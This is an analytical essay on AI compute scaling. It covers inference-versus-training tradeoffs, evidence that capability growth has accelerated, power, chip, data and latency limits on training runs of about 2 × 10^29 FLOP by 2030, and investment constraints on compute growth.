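The developer has to supply the extra computing for reasoning every time someone uses the model. In an example with invented numbers, reasoning lets a model trained with 10^26 FLOP match one trained with 10^27, which saves 9 × 10^26 FLOP. A model with 10^11 parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, so 5,000 extra tokens per answer require 10^15 FLOP. The extra tokens cancel the saving after 900 billion answers, which would take about two and a half years at a billion answers a day.

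Using more computing at run time in place of training compute costs very little for somebody who needs only a few answers. A developer therefore needs much less training compute to show that AI can do a job than to sell that ability to everyone. Extra inference brings forward the date when AI can do a task by more than the date when it can do the task affordably.

Extra computation at run time can also inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort but counted only their training compute. Any estimate made this way attributes the gains from extra run-time computation to better algorithms.

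### Can developers repeat the trick?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks much recent progress was of a kind that developers can't cheaply repeat. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument and replies to it. Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Giving the model about 100 times more inference compute raised its score from around 20% to around 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half the slope for inference, so getting from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

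On this view, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs, and the gains come only when someone pays for those outputs. Developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly at first because it was a small part of the cost of training. Ord believes this growth is approaching its limits. After that, he expects developers to depend on inference scaling, which gives a model more time to think without making each step any smarter. Unlike training costs, inference costs can't be spread over all of a model's users, so progress would become slower and more expensive.

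Epoch AI agrees that longer outputs account for much of the gain but disputes that the cost will stay high. To get about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about 5x a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance generally falls by very roughly 5x to 10x a year. Costs fall because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, newer models reason more concisely, and both chips and the software that runs models improve. At 10x a year, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

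Epoch AI is also sceptical of the 10,000x figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and Ord was estimating slopes from a handful of points. At smaller scales, one improved method of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older method. OpenAI also had little reason to make o1's training efficient when that training was such a small share of the total cost.

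The reply is convincing about abilities that already exist, but a forecast of when a new ability will arrive depends on the first system to cross a threshold, and that system runs at launch prices. It can't benefit from savings that come from imitating a stronger model, because no stronger model exists yet. It can benefit from cheaper chips and better serving software. If these alone cut the cost of a token to a third each year, a developer could use about 100 times as many tokens for the same money after roughly four years. Inference could therefore keep growing on a constant budget, but more slowly than it did when reasoning models first appeared.

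Rising bills can also mean that AI is doing bigger jobs. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes this from AI using more compute relative to what a person would cost. The group estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this share has not risen as the models improved. A model fails half the time at that horizon, so the cost per success is nearer 6%, plus the cost of finding the failures. Even so, Redwood Research has a good case that inference prices are not yet what holds back automation, because the share should have been rising if Ord's worry were already the main constraint.

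Scarcity could still push prices up. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply and predicted higher prices for access to the best models. Supply has since grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, rose 4.6x in a year, while the raw capacity of the chips rose 2.6x.

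### Does training compute still predict capability?

Capability has been rising faster than the growth of training compute can explain. Ho and colleagues tested their capability scores for a change of pace and found one in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 points a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, almost twice as fast. The test is not very reliable, because on simulated data with no acceleration it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

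Later work suggests that the acceleration is probably real. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on Epoch's capability index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. Two straight lines described the data best, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

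The earlier equation can be used to estimate roughly how much progress came from sources other than training compute. If training compute grew 5x a year throughout, it contributed 0.168 × ln(5), or about 0.27 points a year. That leaves 0.08 points a year for everything else before April 2024, equivalent to algorithmic progress of about 1.6x a year, and 0.42 points a year afterwards, equivalent to 12x. These figures are very sensitive to k, and the 12x figure includes the extra inference compute that reasoning models use. But a forecaster who extended the earlier rate would have been badly wrong within a year, even with a perfect forecast of training compute.

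The pace may have changed again. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. Since October 2025, the company's version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with uncertainty, that about 80% of it came from Anthropic using AI in its own research, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders can't check these findings because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

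Some of the jump may instead have come from an unusually large model. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Claude Mythos Preview took about 10^27 FLOP to train, which would be roughly on Epoch AI's long-term trend but might be above Anthropic's own. If so, Anthropic's progress could slow again as its compute returned to trend. METR's data included several newer, unreleased Anthropic models, and Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these make a single jump at Mythos hard to believe.

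Training compute alone is therefore no longer a good predictor of the best AI performance in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. It may still be a better predictor in other fields. Epoch AI found acceleration on every measure except WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. METR warns that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate progress on other work. Estimating when AI will automate programming requires separate assumptions about post-training and inference. The date for automating most jobs depends on how far the gains from these methods spread to work that can't be scored automatically.

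## Which physical limits could stop training runs from growing by 2030?

Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) that it will probably be physically possible to train a model with about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That would be 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and 400 times Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow: electrical power, chips, training data, and latency (the delay while chips wait for one another's results). It assumed that a run could last two to nine months and that a single developer could devote 10% to 40% of the available power or chips to it.

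| Limit | What one run could draw on by 2030 | Largest run in FLOP (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | At least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer for each batch | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

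Epoch AI called a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP "very likely" possible, which sounds more confident than its estimates justify. On a logarithmic scale, that figure is in the middle of its range for the largest run that power across several sites could support. Considering power alone, the odds therefore look closer to even than to certain, although Epoch AI tried to keep its power assumptions conservative.

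### From gigawatts to FLOP

An H100 chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP by running 16,000 H100s for 72 days, which took 27 megawatts of capacity. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected it to need only about 200 times as much power. It projected that chips would do four times as much computation per watt by 2030, that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double that, and that runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

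The calculation also works forwards, from power to compute:

6 × 10^9 W / 1,700 W ≈ 3.5 million H100s' worth of power

3.5 million × 4 × (2 × 10^15 FLOP/s) × 40% ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s

1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s × 216 days ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP

Here 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s is an H100's rated speed with 8-bit numbers, 4 is the efficiency gain and 40% is the utilisation. Compute is proportional to both power and time, so a developer with 3 GW could do half as much in 216 days, or the same amount in 432 days.

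Six gigawatts is a huge amount of power to deliver to one place, though it is little more than 1% of average US electricity generation. Large aluminium smelters, among the most power-intensive factories, draw about 1 GW each. In 2024 nearly 300 data centres shared 5 GW in Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States. The Grand Coulee dam can generate 6.8 GW, and few other American power plants come near that.

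### How much power could one developer get?

Epoch AI estimated that US data centres could draw about 40 GW in 2024. If capacity grew 15% a year, it would reach about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, which comes to 8 GW.

That is enough power for the 6 GW run, but the margin depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If capacity grew only 10% a year, about 11 GW would be left for AI, including 3 GW for the largest run. The estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW because it is so sensitive to assumptions like this one.

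Later forecasts are higher. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, projected that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. They also considered more than 50 GW of AI capacity plausible in the United States by then, well above the 30 GW in the 2024 calculation. They derived the growth in power from the growth in compute: if training compute grows 4.5x a year, chips become 1.4x as efficient and runs get 1.15x longer, power has to grow 2.8x a year. This method estimates how much power developers will want. The two organisations did not model supply limits in detail and warned that growth this fast may not be feasible.

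Developers' plans support the same conclusion. OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 was less than a third of what the 6 GW run would need. The company expects to have more than 10 GW in 2027, and outside forecasters expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 GW by the end of 2026, as Epoch AI reported in May of that year. If OpenAI had 12 GW, the run would take half of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single completed data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3x a year, which is near the bottom of the 2.2x to 2.9x that Epoch AI and EPRI projected for training runs.

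The grid is the main reason to doubt that the power supply can keep up with the growth of training runs. Builders can put up a gas or solar plant in under two years, but in 2024 new plants in the United States were waiting about five years on average for a grid connection, and new transmission lines took about ten. Disputes add to the delay. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts for a data centre directly from a neighbouring nuclear plant, two utilities objected that the data centre would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

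None of this sets a fixed limit on power. A developer can generate its own electricity on site with gas, or with solar panels and batteries, instead of waiting for a grid connection. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010, and China installed over a terawatt of power capacity in a decade. Electricity also costs much less than the chips it runs, so a developer that can afford the chips can afford to pay extra for power. But it still has to order the equipment years ahead and get permission to build.

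### Spreading a run over several sites

A developer that can't get 6 GW in one place can split the training across several sites. Training data pass through a model in batches, and the model's parameters change only once per batch. Each site can therefore process part of a batch on its own and then exchange updates with the others.

The distance between data centres does little to limit the size of a training run. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre linking the main American data-centre hubs. Light takes 55 milliseconds to travel round the loop, and the sites need two trips per batch, so a 300-day run could make about 240 million updates. With batches of 60 million tokens (a size that OpenAI is rumoured to have used for GPT-4) and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, this would allow a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

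The amount of data that sites must exchange is a tighter limit. If one of today's best network switches handled all of a site's traffic, each exchange for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, limiting a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But a site can use many switches, and switches get faster every year. Epoch AI expected links between sites to be roughly 80 to 400 times faster than that single switch by 2030, which would allow runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Laying more fibre is ordinary engineering and costs little compared with a cluster that costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

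Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres, though it did not reveal how far apart they were. Later frontier models have also used several clusters, so the method works at current scales. Nobody has publicly shown it working across sites that each draw gigawatts of power.

### Why very long runs stop paying

Longer runs are the easiest way to get more compute out of a fixed power supply, and Epoch AI's 6 GW figure depends on them. But a long run ties a developer to the chips and methods it had at the start, so a competitor that starts later with better ones can overtake it.

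Suppose a developer has to finish by a certain date and starts t years before it. If chips, budgets and methods together improve by a factor g each year, and the run gets none of these improvements once it has begun, the effective compute it achieves is proportional to

t × g^(−t)

This is largest when t = 1 / ln(g). The best run length is 5.2 months if effective compute grows 10x a year, and 8.7 months if it grows 4x. At 10x growth, a year-long run would have 37% less effective compute than a 5.2-month run that finished on the same day. An earlier Epoch AI analysis similarly found that runs should not exceed six months in its most aggressive scenario, so the usual one-year maximum is generous.

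The rule is less strict in practice, because a developer can add new chips or adopt some better methods partway through a run. It also loosens when progress slows. If chips or power became scarce, developers would gain less by waiting for better hardware, and longer runs would make sense again.

For now, developers seem to prefer short runs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, cites recent reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months. At that length, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 20 GW, more than the top of the range that Epoch AI and EPRI projected. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest runs will need about 10 GW by 2030 for only 10^29 FLOP. Whether power prevents a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP may therefore depend on whether developers will accept a run of seven months.

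### Chips, packaging and memory

Doing 2 × 10^29 FLOP in six months would take 16 million H100-equivalents with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, or twice as many with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year and the speed of each chip by 44% a year, so the total computing power sold would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5x a year, within that range.

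If sales kept growing 2.5x a year, they would rise from roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to over 500 million in 2029. The total ever sold would reach about 870 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need less than 2% of it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs in 2025 used about 2.5% of installed capacity. If sales grew only 1.9x a year, the total would be about 350 million and the run would need almost 5%. A leading developer could manage that, since OpenAI alone had perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

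Keeping up 2.5x growth is harder because AI chips need three scarce inputs. Logic dies do the computing, high-bandwidth memory feeds them data, and advanced packaging joins the two closely enough to work at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic output. These companies can get more logic dies by outbidding phone and computer makers, but they have to wait for new production lines to get more packaging or memory.

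Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does nearly all of it, raised its capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 37,000 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projects 100,000 by the end of 2026. That would slow growth from more than 2x a year to about 1.4x, still above the lowest rate Epoch AI considered in 2024.

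Memory became the bottleneck during 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). All three companies that make high-bandwidth memory have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Newer chips make the shortage worse because each needs more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

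The supply of advanced logic chips could be the next limit. AI chips take up 12% of advanced logic output, so their production could grow roughly eightfold before using all of current output. If computing power sold grows 2.5x a year and each chip gets 1.44x faster, the number of chips grows about 1.7x a year. Epoch AI expected total output of advanced logic to grow only 5% to 20% a year, so AI chips would take up all of it four to six years after 2025, or sooner if chips got faster by getting bigger. A shortage of logic is therefore more likely to limit growth after 2030 than to prevent a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

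### Running out of text

At Chinchilla's ratio, and with the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model's training compute in terms of the number of tokens D is

C = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would train a model with 41 trillion parameters on about 820 trillion tokens. In 2024 the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens of text, not counting duplicates, and that this will grow by half by 2030. The 500 trillion would support a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. The larger web of 2030 would come close to supporting 2 × 10^29, but only if developers used almost every page, which they are not prepared to do. The filtering that produced FineWeb, a collection of web text, removed about 85% of the original data.

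Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times and by adding images, video and sound. The internet has very roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, these would add about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all the text. But the figure of 22 is close to a guess, and Epoch AI considered anything from 2 to 290 possible. Because compute grows with the square of the data, a tenfold error in the number of tokens becomes a hundredfold error in the size of the run, which is why the range for data is so much wider than the others. The estimate also assumes that a second of video is useful in the same way as a sentence, and there is little evidence that training on more video makes a model better at reasoning.

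Developers have probably begun to run short of public human-written text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that training runs could plausibly use it up before 2027. Models have still kept improving in 2026, partly because developers now rely more on data generated by models.

Generated data work best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a model can write a thousand programs, run them against tests and keep the ones that pass. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that generating a whole training set in a similar way would only double the compute needed for a run. The estimate assumes that the new model has ten times the training compute of the older model that writes its data. The older model has about a third as many parameters, and generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, while training on one takes 6. If the older model does ten times as much reasoning per token to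 match the new model's quality, generating the data takes about as much compute as training on them. In that case, a developer with 2 × 10^29 FLOP could use half to generate data and half to train on them.

Reinforcement learning needs even less human data. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its reasoning model R1 on human-provided problems totaling an estimated tens of millions of tokens, and the model produced trillions of tokens while working on them. A developer could therefore use an enormous amount of compute to train on a modest collection of good problems.

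No one knows whether training on model-generated data will keep working at 2 × 10^29 FLOP. A model that learns mostly from its own output may pick up its own mistakes and get worse, a failure called model collapse. It may also fail to learn anything far from what it has already learned. Most kinds of work have no equivalent of the tests used to check a program, and checking the output with a second model will let some errors through. A lack of data is unlikely to make a very large run impossible, since a developer can always generate more, but the extra compute could go into data that teach the model little.

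### The latency wall

More chips let a developer process more data at once, but some steps must wait for others. Each batch must finish before the next can begin. Within a batch, the data go through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards. Chips that share a layer's work must exchange results before starting the next layer. Adding chips doesn't shorten these waits and can lengthen them.

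Epoch AI based its estimate on experiments by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that an Nvidia A100 takes at least about 4.5 microseconds to do a matrix multiplication, however small. Combining the results from eight chips in one server takes another 9.2 microseconds. Each layer involves four multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so each batch takes at least 8 × 13.7 ≈ 110 microseconds per layer.

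The delay at each layer adds up in a very large model. A model with 700 trillion parameters would train on 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, or about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens. To finish in nine months, it would have to process each batch in a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 840 layers at 120 microseconds each. Epoch AI would expect a model of this size to have roughly that many layers, so no larger model could finish in time, and the limit is 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Once chips in different servers have to share a layer, the delay rises to about 400 microseconds and the limit falls to 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

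A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is well below the limit set by latency. Training a model with 41 trillion parameters at that scale would take about 14 million batches. Even if each layer added 400 microseconds of delay per batch, the delays would total roughly three weeks.

Larger batches would raise the limit on the size of training runs, but beyond a certain batch size, adding more data barely improves each update to the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conjecture that this batch size increases as models get better, which would raise the limit about tenfold. Developers could also raise it by building models with fewer layers or connecting their chips more directly.

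Epoch AI's calculation covers the passes through the network but leaves out a delay in reinforcement learning on long tasks. If a model had to work for a day before each score, and learn from that score before its next attempt, a 300-day run would allow only 300 rounds of learning. Developers can run many attempts in parallel, but that doesn't shorten the wait for each score. This delay may become a problem as models train on longer tasks, well before pretraining reaches the latency wall.

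### Is the forecast on course?

The largest training run as of mid-2025, Grok 4, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the largest run has to grow 3.8x a year by the start of 2030, or 3.3x a year by the middle of 2030. Both rates are below the measured trend of 5x a year.

| Growth per year | What would produce it | Date of a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | The trend since 2020 continues | Spring 2029 |
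| 3.6x | Runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces that growth | Early 2030 |
| 3.2x | Epoch AI's fitted trend for runs of fixed length | Autumn 2030 |
| 2.5x | Growth falls to the rate for chip sales | Early 2032 |

The 3.2x estimate has a 90% interval from 2.3x to 4.3x, so the trend could be above or below the target once runs stop getting longer. One Epoch AI estimate is that this will happen around 2027, and another is March 2029.

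The growth rate still needed is uncertain because no estimates have been published since Grok 4. If the largest run kept growing 5x a year until November 2026, growth of 3x a year from then on would be enough to meet the mid-2030 date. If no run has exceeded Grok 4, the largest run now has to grow more than 5x a year.

Data centres are easier to observe than training runs, and they look roughly on course to support steady growth in training compute of 3.8x a year. That growth would require about 3 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2028. If Meta used all 3.7 million H100-equivalents planned for its Hyperion site by January 2028, a six-month run with 8-bit numbers would come to almost 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The Google sites that Epoch AI lists add up to about 6.5 million H100-equivalents by April 2028 and, if linked, could do about 8 × 10^28 FLOP in six months. No company would devote all its computing capacity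 to one run, and some of these sites will open late. But after Hyperion, the capacity of the largest single site would have to double only about twice more to reach 16 million H100-equivalents. At the recent pace of seven months per doubling, that would happen in spring 2029.

### Which limit binds first?

A shortage of memory already limits how many AI chips companies can make, and probably will through 2027. It needn't stop the largest run from growing, because that run uses a small share of the world's chips and its developer can move more chips to it from experiments or from serving customers. Power is the limit most likely to stop a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, because it is harder to reallocate: the run needs gigawatts at a few particular sites at the same time.

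Chip sales suggest the same order. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, chipmakers will have sold 870 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. These would need about 370 GW even if every one were four times as efficient as an H100. Epoch AI and EPRI thought that more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide was plausible by 2030. Either the power supply will grow far faster than they expected, or chip sales will slow down because buyers lack the power to run more chips or the money to buy them.

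Epoch AI thought power would be easier to expand than chip production if developers planned three to five years ahead, because far more companies can build power plants than advanced chip factories. A power shortage is therefore more likely to delay a run by a year or two than to prevent it.

A training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP looks very likely to be possible by 2030, since it needs little more than one site that Meta plans to finish in 2028. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP seems somewhat more likely than not to be possible. There should be enough chips, and latency would not prevent it, but the developer would need either several times more power than any developer had in 2025 or a training period much longer than two months. A run of 2 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030 would be possible only if every constraint turned out favorably, including power at the very top of Epoch AI's range.

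These odds are less reliable than the detailed calculations make them look. Almost all the evidence comes from one organisation, whose later reports reuse many of its earlier assumptions. The four limits are also not independent. The same investment pays for chips and power, so if it ran out, both would fall short.

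## How long can investment keep compute growing?

Better chips supply only part of the growth in training compute, and the rest comes from higher spending. Over the long run, the computation a dollar of hardware buys has grown about 1.4x a year. If spending stopped rising, the compute of new training systems would grow only at that rate, far below the recent 5x a year for training runs. Growth can continue at the recent pace only as long as someone is willing to spend two or three times as much every year.

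### What a frontier model costs

*The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024) puts the cost of training one frontier model at $1,000 in 2017 and nearly $200 million in 2024. The 2017 figure is so low that it exaggerates the growth rate, which has been about 2.4x a year for the most compute-intensive models. *The tension between AI and productivity* (World Commerce Review) projects that at roughly that rate, a single model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, and describes the 2035 figure as implausible.

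These sums include only the part of the hardware's cost attributed to one training run. Buying the whole cluster costs about ten times as much, because it can train several models over its working life. The developer, or a company that leases to it, has to raise the larger sum before there is a model to sell, so the cluster's full price is a better guide to when the money might run out.

### Nesov's arithmetic

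Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, priced whole training systems in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025).

| Year | Training system | Speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | Cost to build | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 7 × 10^18 | Not given | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
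| 2028, on trend | Not specified | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2030, on trend | Not specified | Not given | $770 billion | Not given |

From 2024 to 2026, the cost of a system grows 2.35x a year and the computation per dollar grows 1.42x a year. Extending the cost trend gives the figures for 2028 and 2030. Nesov has also estimated these costs at about $150 billion and $900 billion, using the rounder assumption that cost rises sixfold every two years. He considers the 2028 system borderline plausible, but doubts that anyone will pay for the 2030 one unless AI has by then become far more capable and profitable.

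In the rounder version, a frontier run's compute grows about 14x every two years, and better price-performance supplies only 2.2x of that. If budgets stop growing, the 2.2x is all that remains. In orders of magnitude, growth is then slower by a factor of

log(14) / log(2.2) ≈ 3.3

Between 2022 and 2028, training systems would become about 2,000 times faster. At 1.4x a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take over 22 years, until about 2050. Nesov concludes that if AI hasn't crossed the important thresholds by the end of this decade, it may take a long time to reach them.

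Readers of the post objected that chips could get cheaper quickly, because much of their price is profit. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). One commenter thought that losing most of this margin would cut the cost of a data centre by 30–60%. Nesov replied that even a 60% cut could happen only once and would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter estimated growth from the supply side, with chip production rising 1.3x a year and chips improving 1.2x a year. Compute would then grow 1.56x a year, and the 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22.

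Flat spending is also an extreme case. As Epoch AI points out, a company that spends the same amount on chips every year keeps adding to its stock for years. Growth in its total compute would therefore slow more gradually than the growth in Nesov's figures for single systems.

So far the hardware has kept up with his trend. The trend puts the 2026 system at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, and Colossus 2 had passed that by November 2026. It puts the 2028 system at 15 million, which the largest single site would reach by about spring 2029 if recent growth continues.

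### Longer waits for each step

Growth in compute could slow before investors run out of money. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They will more likely pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and decide whether to fund the next one. Each increase also takes longer than the last, because bigger projects need things that take longer to build.

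| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Get a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Get a new cutting-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

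Upgrading a chip factory takes two years, largely because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Edelman and Ho allowed about three years to build a new factory, plus time for permits.

By one estimate, lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. The same analysis assumes that OpenAI's compute, probably worth over $15 billion in 2025, was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035, reducing average growth over the decade to about 1.5x a year.

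The length of this delay is less certain than its existence. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of only 1.8 orders of magnitude, so a one-year wait per tenfold increase would add less than two years. The delay reaches five years because the waits accumulate as compute grows. If investors commit to the next step before the last one has paid off, much of the delay disappears.

Edelman and Ho give several reasons to doubt their forecast of a slowdown. Investors might not need to wait for a product if benchmarks became better at predicting what a model will earn. Some builders are very fast, such as xAI, which finished Colossus 1 in 122 days. Governments could pay to speed up construction, companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and automation might shorten the work. They also accept that lead times might lengthen by only four months per tenfold step. They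 still expect a slowdown, and it could be worse than they predict if they have missed a bottleneck, such as a shortage of trained workers. The slowdown would affect a developer's total compute first. They thought training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two by taking a larger share of that total.

OpenAI's compute spending has sped up since the 2.2x figure was calculated from its rise from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. If the value of its compute also tripled each year, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth in 2029. Its computing capacity has grown even faster, about 4x a year.

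Meta's Hyperion data centre also looks ahead of the essay's forecast. Edelman and Ho expected it to exceed 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but the site is now due by January 2028. These are early results, and much of the capacity that opened in 2026 was planned when projects were smaller. One small sign of delay is that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

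### What if investors were sure of the returns?

Some economic models suggest that the world invests far too little in AI. Edelman and Ho report that in GATE, one such model, the optimal investment today is $25 trillion, a result they call dubious. That is about 34 times what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

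GATE doesn't explicitly model the lead times in the table. Nobody could spend $25 trillion on chips this year, because the factories to make them don't exist. But the result suggests that the economic limit depends heavily on investors' confidence. If AI's earnings convinced them that automation would pay for itself, they would have reason to spend far more than now, and construction would become the main constraint.

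### A slowdown predicted in 2022

Forecasters have said before that compute growth was about to become unaffordable. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's 2018 trend, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months. They used Google's cloud rates to estimate that a petaFLOPS-day (about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP) cost $450. If the trend had held, a model at the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost over $450 million.

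On this trend, training one model would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) by October 2022, more than a year of the Apollo programme at its peak share of GDP ($450 billion) by October 2024, and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would exceed US GDP by May 2027. Chips would run out at about the same time. By the end of 2025, a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have broken.

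Lohn and Musser were right that the earlier trend in training compute would not continue. GPT-3 was already well below it, and growth since then has been much slower. Even so, Grok 4 used more than a thousand times as much compute as GPT-3. Lohn and Musser had expected progress to depend much more on efficiency and specialised applications than on large increases in compute, and had advised policymakers to prioritise talent over computing power. They also thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend $13 billion to train one model. Developers are now building training systems that cost about twice that, though each can train several models.

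Their estimate for GPT-4 was much better. They guessed that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute works out to about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days.

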